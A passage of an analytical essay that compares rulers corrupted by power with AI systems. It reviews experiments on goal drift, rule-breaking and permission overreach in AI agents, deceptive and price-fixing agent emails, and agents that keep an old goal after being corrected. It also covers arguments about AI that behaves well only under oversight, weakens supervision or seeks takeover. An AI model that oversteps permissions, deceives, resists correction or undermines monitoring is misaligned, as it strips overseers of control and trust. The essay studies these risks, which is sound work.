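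The drift score measured how much this pressure reduced the share of its budget that an agent put into the right stocks. A fall from 80% to 60%, for example, gave a score of 0.2. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 with a plain instruction to maximize profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 with a plain instruction to minimize emissions. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift sharply in every case.

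In a harder version, the agent first had to pursue profit as a temporary means to its real goal of cutting emissions, then return to that goal once the fund had grown large enough. This is a closer parallel to politics, where a reformer might take emergency powers to save a republic and have to give them up afterwards. Three of the four models drifted substantially, and drifted more the longer the temporary phase lasted. The models were worse at selling polluting stocks they already owned than at refusing to buy new ones. GPT-4o mini drifted after only 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet held almost perfectly to its goal even after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens.

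To find the cause, Arike and colleagues then replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so the length of the record explained little of it. When they filled the phase with examples of the agent replying in nonsense, drift rose. The agents seem to have continued their own earlier pattern of behaviour, somewhat as people do out of habit. Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

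Their agents received goals as written instructions, which resemble an oath of office more than a ruler's character. Two experiments from 2026 suggest that this difference matters. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three programming agents a written rule and a series of twelve tasks, with comments in the code arguing against the rule. Violations tended to increase as the tasks went on, mostly when the rule conflicted with security or privacy, which the models' training had apparently taught them to value. When the rule favoured speed over security, GPT-5 mini was breaking it in every run by the ninth task. Rules that protected security held up well, but Grok Code Fast 1 dropped a privacy rule under pressure. Over time, then, the agents tended to move away from their instructions and towards the values they had learned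 in training, which is reassuring only if the training went well.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, studied how AI agents forget rules. When an agent's record grows too long, the surrounding software usually replaces the older part with a short summary. Chen gave seven models rules such as never to email anyone outside the company, let the record grow, and then asked for something the rule forbade. No model broke a rule while it could still read it. After one round of summarizing, the agents broke the rules in 30% of cases. They did so only when the summary had dropped the rule, and then 38% of the time.

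Violations of ordinary company rules rose by 50 percentage points. Violations of basic safety norms, such as not deleting a live database, rose by only 6, because models tend to refuse dangerous requests even without being told. Losing a rule in summarizing is the closest counterpart to an old king's failing memory, but it is easy to fix. When Chen exempted the rule from summarizing, which used about 47 tokens, violations fell back to zero.

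Agents can also stop doing their job. *ReLiveGym* (2026), a set of tests in which agents run for weeks, includes a Claude Haiku agent that had to deliver a daily digest. It worked normally for a week, slept for three weeks, and on the last day tried to hand in everything it had missed. This was one run, and it looks more like neglect than a new ambition.

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) covers the longest simulated period, one year. It examines 2,583 emails between agents that ran competing vending-machine businesses, with instructions to make a profit and none about honesty. About 12.6% of the emails were misaligned, meaning that they contained false claims, manipulation, threats or attempts to fix prices. The odds that an email was misaligned fell by about a tenth every 30 simulated days, which would leave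 them at roughly a quarter of their starting level by the end of the year. The researchers had expected the opposite, partly because agents with a known end date have less and less reason to protect their reputation, much like Olson's departing bandit.

Agents whose businesses went bankrupt dropped out, so the survivors might just have been better behaved, as long-serving rulers might be more ruthless. Li and colleagues checked this by comparing each agent with itself, and the decline in misaligned emails remained. They cannot say what caused it. Circumstances had a clearer effect than time did. The odds of a misaligned email were 1.58 times as high when an agent was short of stock, and 1.65 times as high when it had recently received one from the same correspondent.

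### Whether more capable models drift more

In the stock-market test, newer models drift less. Arike and colleagues had found mixed results. Under a plain instruction to maximize profit, the two stronger models drifted more (scores above 0.9) than the two weaker ones (0.5 to 0.6), but Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted by far the least when models had to return to their original goal after a temporary one. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure test with newer models, using firm instructions and ten runs for each model. Every newer model stayed at or near zero drift for all 30 steps, and only the old GPT-4o mini drifted.

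The newer models were less steady when they took over from GPT-4o mini partway through and inherited the record of its mistakes. Many of them carried on in the same direction, much like a new minister who takes over a corrupt department and follows its habits. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted. In a simulated hospital queue, most of the models recovered much better, so the result depends on the task.

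Steadiness can also be a fault. Menon and colleagues ran models with one goal for 15 steps, then changed their instructions to the opposite goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old one. An operator trying to correct these agents would have failed, yet the agents would have scored well on a test that measured only how closely they followed their first instructions.

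In the vending-machine study, a model's rank in ability did not predict how often it sent misaligned emails. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, found that more capable models misbehaved more. The study tested 13 models on tasks that they could finish properly but that also offered a tempting shortcut beyond their permissions. For instance, an agent drafting an email might search a manager's mailbox for useful details. The Llama models completed between 27% and 63% of the tasks and overstepped their permissions in fewer than 18% of runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the Qwen models completed at least 90% and overstepped in 43% to 61%.

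Some of this difference arises because a model that does little has few chances to overstep. Ability does not fully explain it, since the largest Qwen model overstepped less often than a much smaller one that completed about as many tasks. The shortcuts were rarely necessary, because at least one model finished 86% of the tasks without taking any. Each test lasted a single session, so long tenure cannot explain why agents overstepped, for example by searching the mailbox.

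## Changed options or changed goals

An agent that searches a manager's mailbox because nothing blocks it may have the same goals as one that leaves the mailbox alone because it lacks the password. It is similarly hard to tell whether a ruler's goals have changed. Suppose a president governs honestly for six years and steals for the next six. Historians would see the same thefts under any of three explanations. He may have come to want money more. He may have wanted it just as much from the start and found in the seventh year that the auditors had gone. Or he may have come to believe something new, for instance that his rivals were about to overthrow him and he needed a fund abroad.

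### The ring of Gyges

Plato's *Republic* gives the classic account of a man whose options change. Glaucon, one of the speakers, tells of Gyges, a shepherd in the service of the king of Lydia. Gyges takes a gold ring from a corpse and discovers that turning it inward makes him invisible. He then gets himself chosen as a messenger to the court, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the kingdom.

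Nothing in the story suggests that the ring changed what Gyges wanted. It let him act without being stopped. Glaucon then imagines giving one such ring to a just man and another to an unjust man. He predicts that both would steal and kill as they pleased, because people act justly only when they lack the power to get away with injustice. In Plato's dialogue, Glaucon does not believe this argument himself and makes it in the hope that Socrates will refute it.

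Glaucon has no evidence for his prediction, but he understands what a good test would require. It must remove the rewards for justice as well as the punishment for injustice, because a man with a reputation for justice collects honours, and observers could not tell whether he cared about justice or about the honours. So Glaucon asks his listeners to imagine a just man whom everyone takes for the worst of men, and who stays just until he dies. Few real people face anything like this. A president under a free press wins praise for honesty and risks prison for theft, so his clean record could come from honesty or from self-interest. An AI system in training is in much the same position, because its good behaviour gets good scores.

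### Looking at costs before tastes

Economists often call what people want their "tastes". Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". They argued that when people's behaviour changes, an economist should look for a change in what they can afford or in the money, time, effort and information their choices require. They objected to explanations by taste because these end the inquiry too early, since anyone can explain any change by supposing that people started to like something else.

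Stigler and Becker tested the rule on cases that seem to need a change of taste. Someone who listens to a lot of good music usually comes to want more of it. They suggested that practice makes people better listeners, so that they get more enjoyment from each hour. Because enjoyment then takes less time to get, people seek more of it, with the same tastes as before. Corruption could work in a similar way. An official who has stolen once already has a foreign account, a discreet banker and accomplices with good reason to keep quiet, so his second theft is easier than his first. If he steals more as a result, he would seem to an outsider to be getting greedier, even though his tastes had not changed.

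Stigler and Becker discuss a passage in which John Stuart Mill says that rulers follow the habits of their class and the maxims of their predecessors, sometimes against their own interests. They answer that making a fresh decision takes information and effort, so a habit can be the efficient choice, especially when a change may not last. On this view, a ruler whose position has just become secure may stay cautious for years before he takes advantage of it. His conduct would get worse slowly even though his goals never changed, so a gradual decline is not evidence that power has changed his goals.

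Stigler and Becker admitted that nobody can prove their claim directly. It is also hard to refute, because a defender can always suppose that a hidden constraint has changed when no visible one has. Their idea that tastes hardly differ between people seems especially doubtful for rulers, since two generals with equally loyal armies and equally weak courts may behave very differently. But they sensibly look for changed constraints first, and anyone who claims that power changed a ruler's goals should do the same.

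Costs and goals are still not enough to explain a choice, because behaviour also depends on expectations (*Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics*, 2009). A ruler responds to the punishment he expects, which may differ from the one he would get.

### Changed beliefs and the "Ryazan miracle"

Nikita Khrushchev, who led the Soviet Union from the mid-1950s to 1964, is an example of a ruler who acted on a mistaken belief. According to LSE (2023), a page from the London School of Economics, he declared in 1957 that the country would match American meat production per person by 1960, although his economists warned him that this was unrealistic. He hoped to make an example of Ryazan, a farming region south-east of Moscow. Its party leader, Aleksei Larionov, reported that milk yields there had tripled between 1953 and 1958, which suggested that the region might do the same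 with meat.

Gorlizki (2013), in *Scandal in Riazan*, reconstructed what happened next from party archives. The region had delivered about 48,000 tons of meat in 1958, and its party conference pledged 75,000 for 1959. Within days an official arrived from Moscow and asked, supposedly on Khrushchev's behalf, for 150,000. In December 1959 national newspapers celebrated the region for reaching 150,000 tons. Investigators found the following autumn that it had really delivered about 60,000.

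Local officials had filled the gap in three ways. They bought 39,500 tons elsewhere, some of it from shops in Moscow. They counted 31,200 tons of cattle supposedly still being fattened on the farms, including some animals they had counted twice and others they had invented. At least 16,800 tons came from circular sales, in which shops sold meat back to the farms and the farms delivered it again as new, often exchanging only false receipts.

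Khrushchev already wanted more meat for Soviet citizens and had the power to demand it. The reports from Ryazan changed what he thought was possible. Some of the earlier milk figures had been false too, so his confidence in the region was partly based on an older fraud. Attempts to correct the reports failed. In April 1960 Aleksei Evtiukhin, who worked in a local procurement office, wrote to Khrushchev and to the party's disciplinary commission to ask where the meat was. The district party secretary collected more than sixty signatures from local dignitaries who called Evtiukhin a slanderer, and Evtiukhin backed down. Averkii Aristov, a senior party official, later defended Moscow's acceptance of a similar denial from another district by asking, "How could we not believe, when so many comrades had signed?"

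Khrushchev's reaction to the truth supports the view that he had been mistaken. He approved investigations in other regions, which led to the largest purge of regional party leaders after Stalin. A ruler who only wanted good headlines would have had little reason to look for more fraud. Zelenin's *N.S. Khrushchev's Agrarian Policy and Agriculture in the USSR* likewise describes sincere efforts to reform farming that failed partly because the leadership made bad decisions and believed communism would soon be achieved.

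But his beliefs do not explain everything. He had ignored his economists and made honesty dangerous for his subordinates. One anonymous letter writer said that objecting would have meant opposing Khrushchev himself and perhaps never working again. After the scandal broke, Aristov protected Khrushchev's reputation with an official account in which Ryazan had delivered about 100,000 tons. At least one other member of the top leadership knew this was untrue.

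Setting a foolish target is poor judgement rather than drift in office, but seizing cattle from farms and private citizens to meet it comes closer to drift. A false belief can also lead to repression without any change in a ruler's goals or real options. If his police chief wrongly convinces him that the opposition is planning a coup, he may jail its leaders.

### A model with three rulers

A small model with invented numbers shows how the three explanations differ. A ruler can take units of public money, each worth 1 to him. He cares somewhat about the public, so regret takes away 0.4 of that value. He also sees a 40% chance of a punishment of 2 per unit, which makes his expected penalty 0.8. Taking a unit would leave him with 1 − 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.2, so he takes nothing.

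| Ruler | Gain | Concern for the public | Expected penalty | Result per unit | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ruler, early | 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.2 | Takes nothing |
| First ruler, once secure | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | +0.4 | Takes everything |
| Second ruler, early | 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.2 | Takes nothing |
| Second ruler, after losing concern | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | +0.1 | Takes everything |
| Third ruler, with no penalty at all | 1 | 1.1 | 0 | −0.1 | Takes nothing |

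The first ruler brings the courts under his control, which cuts his chance of punishment to 10% and his expected penalty to 0.2. He then takes everything he can, although he cares about the public as much as before. The second ruler remains subject to the courts, but his concern for the public falls from 0.4 to 0.1, perhaps after years of flattery, which is enough to make theft worthwhile.

If reformers restore the courts and return the penalty to 0.8, the first ruler stops. The second ruler doesn't, because he began stealing when the penalty was 0.8, and only a penalty above 0.9 would deter him. The third ruler never takes anything, even when nobody could punish him, but if each unit were worth 1.5 to him, he would start taking too once he was secure.

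The same model covers mistaken beliefs. Suppose the courts still punish 40% of thefts, but the first ruler's advisers have told him the figure is 10%. He takes everything, though his goals and actual risks haven't changed, and stops when he learns the true figure.

Real rulers rarely go from honesty to total plunder overnight. Rulers in the model do, because each unit they take is worth the same to them. If each further unit were worth less to them, they would stop partway, and their conduct would worsen gradually as the penalty fell.

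At first, when the expected penalty is 0.8, all three rulers take nothing, which shows only that each ruler's concern is above 0.2. This is why *instrumental friendliness*, good treatment of others that lasts only while the agent gains by it, is hard to detect. It doesn't require hatred or lies. The first ruler cares somewhat about his people and may sincerely think of himself as honest, since he has never had the chance to find out otherwise.

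### King Lear and the Volkswagen

In Karnofsky's King Lear problem, the AI system corresponds to Lear's daughters. Developers are in Lear's position while they can still decide whether to modify the system, shut it down or release it.

King Lear's daughters fit the changed-options reading best, because they seem to despise their father as soon as he can no longer disinherit them. Volkswagen fits it too. The company's goal was to sell cars, both in the laboratory and on the road, but it faced no penalty for dirty exhaust on the road, where nobody was measuring. Karnofsky guesses on Cold Takes that regulators caught the company through road tests and by working out how the cheating software worked. The second method may not work for AI, because the inside of a neural network may be too hard to understand.

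He separates this from what he calls the Lance Armstrong problem, named after the cyclist who seemed clean while secretly using banned drugs. In the King Lear problem, the system really does behave well for now, but it may not continue to.

The two problems arise together when developers try to fix bad behaviour. Suppose they notice a system falsifying its results, change the training and see fewer incidents. The system may have become less deceptive, or better at deceiving them. It may also have become better at judging when they would catch it, and now cheat only when they wouldn't. Karnofsky points out that this last outcome could be useful if audits were common enough. Such a system resembles the first ruler, who is not dangerous while the courts work.

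He mentions two lines of research that might help. If developers could be sure that no AI was deceiving them, they could ask one AI whether another would seize power given the chance. They could also simulate opportunities to seize power and train systems to refuse them. The second method depends on how convincing the simulation is, since a system that recognizes it may learn only how to behave in simulations.

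Karnofsky ends with an analogy from Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from AI. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, using only a job interview or a work trial, without references. Some applicants want to help, some want to please the child from day to day, and others want to steal the company. All of them have reason to behave well in the trial.

### When an AI system would seek power

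None of this explains why an AI system would want power. In the second essay of his series on the alignment problem, Carlsmith sets out conditions he thinks a system must meet before it seeks power against its makers' wishes.

Some of these conditions concern how the system acts. It has to make plans, including some that involve seizing power, and choose between them. Its behaviour has to follow from those plans, and it has to stick to one long enough to carry it out. Other conditions concern what the system wants. It must care about some result in the world, over a long enough period to gain power and then use it. A system with ten minutes to finish a programming task has no time to profit from breaking into other computers. Carlsmith expects companies to build systems that meet most of these conditions simply because they want AI that can do long, complicated jobs.

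The last condition is that seeking power looks better to the system, all things considered, than its best alternative. This depends on how content it is with that alternative, how much it wants the power, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, how bad failure would be and how likely success is. Power can be useful for almost any goal and still not be worth the risk, and he criticizes earlier work, including his own, for concluding too quickly from its usefulness that an AI would try to take it.

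His example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal about 10 million dollars. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it, and if she does, she will have to live abroad under a new identity. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose her job is worth 5 to her, the money in exile is worth 12, her aversion to lying and stealing subtracts 4, and failure is worth −10. Success is then worth 8. With even odds the theft is worth −1 on average, so she keeps her job. With a 95% chance of success it is worth 7.1, so she steals, although her character has not changed. If her aversion subtracted 8 instead, success would be worth only 4, and she would keep her job even if she were certain to succeed.

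Carlsmith distinguishes two ways to keep her honest. *Option control* shapes what an agent can do, and *motivation control* shapes what it wants. Societies use both against crime, making theft difficult and teaching children that it is wrong. The first ruler's early honesty also needed both. Neither his concern of 0.4 nor the penalty of 0.8 would have restrained him alone, but together they exceeded the 1 he could gain.

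Carlsmith thinks the classic argument about AI takeover assumes a system so powerful that an attempt would almost certainly succeed. Such a system can ignore the consequences of failure, as a secure ruler can ignore the courts. Its scruples may not stop it either, because it can look for a route they don't forbid, just as a ruler who would never break the constitution may have a new one written. So even a slight wish for power could be enough to lead it to take over. Carlsmith thinks it is plausible but not inevitable that an AI system could become this powerful, because other AI systems will exist by then and people may use them to keep it in check.

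In Carlsmith's account, an agent's options depend partly on its own picture of the world. Growing capability can correct an AI system's mistakes about what it could do, but this is not always good. Carlsmith imagines a sociopath who feels no guilt and would gladly rob an elderly neighbour, but has never thought of it. Better information would make this man more dangerous, though it would probably have improved Khrushchev's conduct.

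Goals and options can also affect each other. Carlsmith mentions that a system might first seek power because it is useful and later, after training has rewarded this often enough, want power for its own sake. Many people come to want money in the same way. He sets this aside because judging it would require more detailed evidence about how training forms an AI's motives. If it does happen, restoring the old penalties may come too late, because the system's goals will already have changed, like the second ruler's.

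### What each reading means for the thesis

If rulers get worse because their options change, their history is not evidence that power alters goals, so it can't support the argument that power would corrupt even a sincerely well-meaning AI system. But Soares's thesis does not depend on power changing goals. He expects alignment to turn out to have been shallow all along, just as the first ruler's concern for the public was 0.4 throughout. In his comparison with evolution, contraception likewise gave people a new option without changing their appetites, which had never aimed at passing on genes.

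So the changed-options reading gives premise 2 a clear meaning: the good conduct depended on conditions that later went away. This reading is less informative about AI than it may seem, because how much an AI system cares about people depends on its training. Suppose developers supervise a system closely enough to impose an expected penalty of 0.8. A system with a concern of 0.3 and one with a concern of 1.1 then behave identically and get the same score, so training on that score creates no pressure to increase the lower concern or reduce the higher one. Which system developers get depends on other things, perhaps including the human writing from which it first learned.

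If power changes a system's goals, the system could honestly pass a perfect test of those goals and still go bad afterwards, so developers would have to keep testing it. If power changes only its options, one such test would be enough to decide whether to trust it with power. Experiments on goal drift have looked for changes in goals over long tasks, but not in systems that held real power.

The remedies differ as well. If a ruler's options have changed, the country needs to restore its courts, auditors and elections. An AI system in that position needs narrower permissions, monitoring and a reliable way to shut it down, and people must keep these in place for as long as the system's own concern is too weak. A ruler whose goals have changed may need a harsher penalty than the one that used to restrain him, or may have to be replaced. Developers would have to retrain or replace an AI system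 whose goals have changed. A ruler with false beliefs needs a free press and advisers who can safely contradict him, and an AI system with false beliefs needs accurate records and instructions.

Outsiders seldom know whether a ruler has changed because he became secure or because he stopped caring. Term limits have the advantage of removing him in either case. Restoring the penalty can test which it was, because a ruler who becomes honest again was probably responding to his options. But a ruler who is secure enough to steal can often stop anyone from restoring the penalty, and a sufficiently capable AI system might do the same.

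### Whether good conduct under the options actually met is enough

Someone could reply that it doesn't matter what an agent would do with options it never gets. The first ruler harms nobody while the courts work. People in most countries don't ask how their prime minister would behave as an absolute monarch, because they don't intend to make him one.

Carlsmith makes a careful version of this case in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, written shortly before he took a job at the AI company Anthropic. He is responding to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that current training methods would give a superintelligent AI strange motives, with disastrous results. Carlsmith accepts that the motives may be strange but thinks the book too often treats any imperfection in them as fatal. In his view, a system needs to be safe only in the dangerous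 situations it will actually meet, where it must either follow its instructions or fail harmlessly.

He compares this to software that recognizes cats in photographs. Such programs can make mistakes no human would make, especially on images altered to fool them, yet they work well on most new pictures. He also imagines two AI systems, one that values honesty and one that values "schmonesty", a close substitute that leads to the same behaviour in training but differs in some other cases. On his account, the difference would be dangerous only if the system met one of those other cases and could seize power in it.

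This is a good answer to anyone who demands perfect motives, but a weaker reason to rely on instrumental friendliness, because an agent can change its own options. Suppose there are 100 units of public money. Once the first ruler has cut his penalty to 0.2, he gains 0.4 on each unit, or 40 in all, so he would pay up to 40 to bring the courts under his control. The penalty that keeps him honest also gives him a motive to remove it. The third ruler would pay nothing, because he has no use for weaker courts. An AI system that behaves well only under supervision could likewise have a reason to weaken that supervision, if it plans far enough ahead.

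Developers also get no second attempt after the worst failure, a problem Carlsmith calls "generalization without room for mistakes". By contrast, a country that misjudges a president can sometimes vote him out and write a better constitution. Carlsmith adds that one success would not solve the problem, because a more capable system would bring new dangerous situations, each with its own risk of a final mistake. He still sees reasons not to despair, since engineers landed people on the moon without a full rehearsal, and he is confident that his best friend Bob would not kill him, although Bob has never had a safe opportunity to do so.

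Trust in Bob rests on years of seeing how he behaves and on general knowledge of people. Developers lack that familiarity with AI, but they can run a system through an enormous range of situations at high speed, change one detail at a time and compare versions with different training, which no one could do with a friend. Carlsmith expects that AI systems may soon have had far more behavioural testing than any human in a position of trust. Even so, he writes that relying on AI systems with strange motives and greater than human intelligence to refuse power "seems extremely dangerous", and that if people have to do it, they should move quickly to a safer arrangement.

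## Drives that evolution gave to humans

Natural selection may have given humans a tendency to misuse power, and AI systems have no such ancestry. If that tendency explains why rulers get worse, it counts against premise 4, that AI systems share the cause. Yudkowsky made an argument of this kind in 2008, when he tried to explain why power corrupts people.

### A response that waits for power

His account starts with how many descendants a person leaves. A chief who takes many wives and gives his children extra meat leaves more offspring than one who doesn't, but nobody becomes chief by promising to do this. A candidate could lie about his plans, but people lie imperfectly and their neighbours often notice. A rebel who honestly believes that the present chief is corrupt and the tribe would be better off without him has nothing to hide. Once he wins, he finds that he enjoys power, and he comes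 to feel that he has earned extra wives and that his children deserve more than other people's.

The rebel has a response that stays inactive until he gains power, and he has no secret plan. A child similarly has the biology of puberty without knowing what it will feel like. A table with invented numbers illustrates why natural selection might favour such a person.

| Character | Chance of becoming chief | Children if chief | Children if not | Average number of children |
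|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans to exploit the tribe and lies about it | 10% | 8 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Sincere, and stays decent as chief | 30% | 4 | 3 | 3.3 |
| Sincere, then exploits the tribe as chief | 30% | 8 | 3 | 4.5 |

The man who is sincere before he takes power and exploitative afterward does best, and he would pass a perfect lie detector test the day before he took over. To an outsider he would look like the ruler in the earlier model whose concern for the public fell from 0.4 to 0.1, although he was born with the tendency to lose that concern.

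Yudkowsky says he once felt something like this. After a reporter wrote an unfair article about him, he began to write his own version of events. It occurred to him that he could tell only his side and nobody would correct him, and the thought gave him a rush of pleasure that took some minutes to fade. This is one man's introspection, and he may simply have been enjoying the idea of revenge.

In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people run on "corrupted hardware", so the feeling that it would be right to seize power is poor evidence that it would be. People should therefore follow a rule against cheating to gain power, even for the good of the tribe. He would not impose this rule on a society of AIs that judged such matters accurately. He uses "Friendly AI" to mean a system whose designers have succeeded in giving it good goals, and writes that for such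 a system to be corrupted by power would be like it "starting to bleed red blood", because the tendency comes from particular brain circuits that human genes build.

His account gives a further reason to expect a difference. A dormant response to power can evolve only if many ancestors gained power and passed on their tendencies in using it. No AI system descends from systems that took over a country, so training has had no such episodes to reward. Training can include games in which a system gathers resources and dominates opponents, but that is much narrower practice.

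### Why Yudkowsky could also defend the thesis

Yudkowsky later became one of the best-known proponents of the thesis, which is consistent with his earlier position. In 2008 he was describing a system that already had good goals, and he denied that power alone would corrupt it. The thesis is about systems that developers build without knowing how to give them good goals. He was worried about those in 2008 too, and published a chapter that year on AI as a danger to the whole world.

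An AI system that already has bad goals doesn't need to be corrupted by power. It may have behaved well while it was weak only because this served its goals, as in the King Lear problem that Karnofsky describes on Cold Takes.

If Yudkowsky's explanation of corruption is right, then, the history of rulers is weak evidence for a thesis that he himself defends.

### Foragers, harems and dictators

For most of the human past, people lived in small hunter-gatherer bands, and many recent bands have had no chief to overthrow. Yudkowsky did not know this when he first thought of his explanation, and he later called it an important objection. In a 1993 article, the anthropologist Christopher Boehm surveyed 48 small-scale societies and described how their members kept would-be bosses in check by criticizing them, laughing at them, ignoring their orders and, in extreme cases, deserting or killing them.

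Such treatment would change the table. If a chief who exploited the band risked exile or death and so averaged only two children, men who would turn exploitative as chief would average 2.7 children, compared with 3.3 for men who would stay decent. Selection would then favour lasting decency.

But Boehm's evidence also supports Yudkowsky a little. People would hardly work so hard to prevent domination if nobody ever attempted it, and Boehm himself concluded that humans have an inborn wish to dominate as well as a strong dislike of being dominated. Humans have also farmed for about ten thousand years, with much larger differences in power. That was long enough for some genetic change, such as the spread of the ability to digest milk as adults.

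The anthropologist Laura Betzig studied those more unequal societies. In *Despotism and Differential Reproduction* (1986), she compared about a hundred societies and found that the men at the top had more wives and concubines in societies where they could harm others without punishment. In later work on six early civilizations, including Egypt, China and the Inca empire, she described powerful men who kept hundreds of women. Her work is good evidence for Yudkowsky's first step, that power once brought more descendants.

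It gives less support to the rest of his story. Many of Betzig's despots inherited their thrones, so they never had to persuade anyone of their good intentions. Their harems can also be explained without a special response to power. A man with ordinary sexual desires and an ordinary fondness for his own children might do the same things once nobody could refuse him, and power would then have changed his options rather than his desires.

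Hitler and Stalin pose another problem for the account. They had about as much power as anyone in history and did not use it to have large families. Hitler had no known children, and Stalin reportedly refused to exchange a captured German field marshal for his own son. Hitler grew rich on book royalties and kept a large house in the Alps, but luxury explains very little of what either man did. Both used their power mostly to get more of it and to destroy people they considered enemies.

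Yudkowsky answers that people follow their feelings rather than their genetic interests, so a man can pursue power because it feels good and ignore the harem. This is reasonable, but it makes the account hard to test, because a ruler who lives in luxury and one who lives simply now both fit it. Stalin is also a poor example of an idealist corrupted by power. In 1907, ten years before his party took power, he helped organize a bank robbery in Tiflis that killed about forty people.

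George Washington is Yudkowsky's example of someone who resisted the temptation. In 1782 one of his officers, Lewis Nicola, suggested that he become king, and Washington rebuked him. He gave up command of the army in December 1783 and left the presidency in 1797 after two terms. Yudkowsky concludes that people can overcome the temptation, perhaps with only a little knowledge of history and a habit of thinking of it as a sin.

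The crown may also not have tempted Washington much. He was rich, had no children of his own to inherit it, and already had almost unlimited power over the people he enslaved. He kept that power until he died, when more than 300 enslaved people lived on his estate. His refusal shows that a man can turn down supreme office, but not whether he felt the pull that Yudkowsky describes.

### What happens when experimenters hand out power

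Historical cases mix people who wanted power with people whom power changed. Psychologists can avoid this problem by assigning power at random, but only in small amounts and for a short time.

*Power, Approach, and Inhibition* (2003), by Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson, proposed the most influential theory of how power affects behaviour. It holds that powerful people meet more rewards and fewer threats, so they pay more attention to possible gains and pursue them more readily, while people without power watch for threats and hold back. *Notes on the Psychology of Power*, a research digest, lists behaviour that psychologists have linked to power, such as taking more cookies from a shared plate and scattering the crumbs. The cookie experiment comes from an unpublished manuscript. The digest also warns that most such studies used small groups of students, and advises readers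 to check any paper by Diederik Stapel, a Dutch psychologist who invented data.

In this theory, power releases wishes that people already have, so its effect should depend on the person. DeCelles, DeRue, Margolis and Ceranic tested this in 2012 with a survey of 173 working adults and an experiment on 102 students. They first measured moral identity, which is how much being a moral person matters to someone. Half of the students then wrote about a time they had felt powerful, and the other half wrote about an ordinary day. Afterwards, each student could take up to 10 points from a shared pool.

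Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points whatever their moral identity. Among those who had written about power, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 points and those with a strong one took about 5.5. So power seemed to make some people more generous, which does not fit a single evolved response that makes everyone more selfish. But the students were remembering power rather than holding it, and they may have guessed what the experimenter hoped to see.

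For the first study in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues recruited 478 business students in Switzerland and randomly made 162 of them leaders. Each leader divided points, later exchanged for cash, between himself and one or three anonymous followers in the same room. By default he got 220 points and each follower got 190. He could choose a fairer split, or gain 50 points at a cost of 60 to his followers. Some leaders could also gain 150 points at a cost of 180 to their followers.

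About 39% of leaders with one follower and no extra option made a selfish choice. The figure was 61% for leaders with three followers, 59% for those with the extra option and 78% for those with both.

Bendahan and colleagues explain this by supposing that power lowers the discomfort people feel when they break a social norm, which would be a change in the leader's own motives. Their first study cannot establish this, because the extra option offered three times the prize and because three followers shared the loss. A leader who gained 50 points took 60 from a single follower but only 20 from each of three, and someone whose values had not changed might find the second case easier to accept.

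The second study followed 168 leaders as each made fifteen decisions. Before the game, the researchers asked all the participants what a responsible leader should choose. Only about 3% picked the selfish option, and the researchers told the participants so. During the game, 72 of the leaders, chosen at random, received two more followers after the fifth decision and a more selfish option after the tenth. Leaders who scored high on an honesty test made fewer selfish choices at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. Selfish choices were most common among leaders who had both high power and a high natural level of testosterone.

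In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues repeated the design of the first study with students at another European university and analysed the choices of 149 leaders. Leaders who had the extra option again chose selfishly more often. Without it, 24% of leaders with one follower and 26% of those with three chose selfishly; with it, 53% and 47% did. The number of followers made no difference to these choices, but having three followers made leaders' reasoning about unrelated moral dilemmas less principled.

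Even the effect of the extra option was fragile. Giurge and colleagues left out 14 leaders from sessions so small that people might have guessed who their leader was. When they included these leaders, the effect was no longer statistically significant. The researchers suggest that leaders behave better when they can tell who their followers are.

The evidence on testosterone has held up less well. *Testosterone Administration Decreases Generosity in the Ultimatum Game* (Zak, Kurzban and colleagues, 2009) reports that 25 men offering a stranger part of a sum of money were 27% less generous on testosterone than on a placebo. *Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences* (Dreber, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of 1,000 men, half of whom received a placebo, that tested nine predictions about generosity, trust, competition and risk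 and confirmed none. When the men could give away any part of ten dollars, the two groups differed by about four cents.

One dose does not show the effect of years of high testosterone. Hair samples give some idea of it because they reflect a longer period, and *No evidence for an association of testosterone and cortisol hair concentrations* (2024) found no link in young adults between testosterone in hair and the amount they shared in a similar game. Neither study repeated the combination that mattered to Bendahan and colleagues, a naturally high level together with growing power. The University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* describes a separate experiment on 206 people that supports the importance of this combination. The researchers told everyone they had the best score for leadership but made only half of them boss of a group task. Bosses with high testosterone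 became more likely to feel entitled to special treatment.

Other claims about power have failed larger tests. A 2010 experiment on 42 people reported that standing in a dominant posture raised testosterone, but a 2015 attempt with 200 people found no such change. *On power and its corrupting effects*, a 2023 review, still repeats the original claim. Many Labs 3, which ran the same experiments at twenty universities, did not reproduce the finding that people become worse at taking someone else's point of view after recalling a time when they had power. *When those who know do share* reports five experiments, with 1,305 people in total, in which power did not make people keep useful information from their group.

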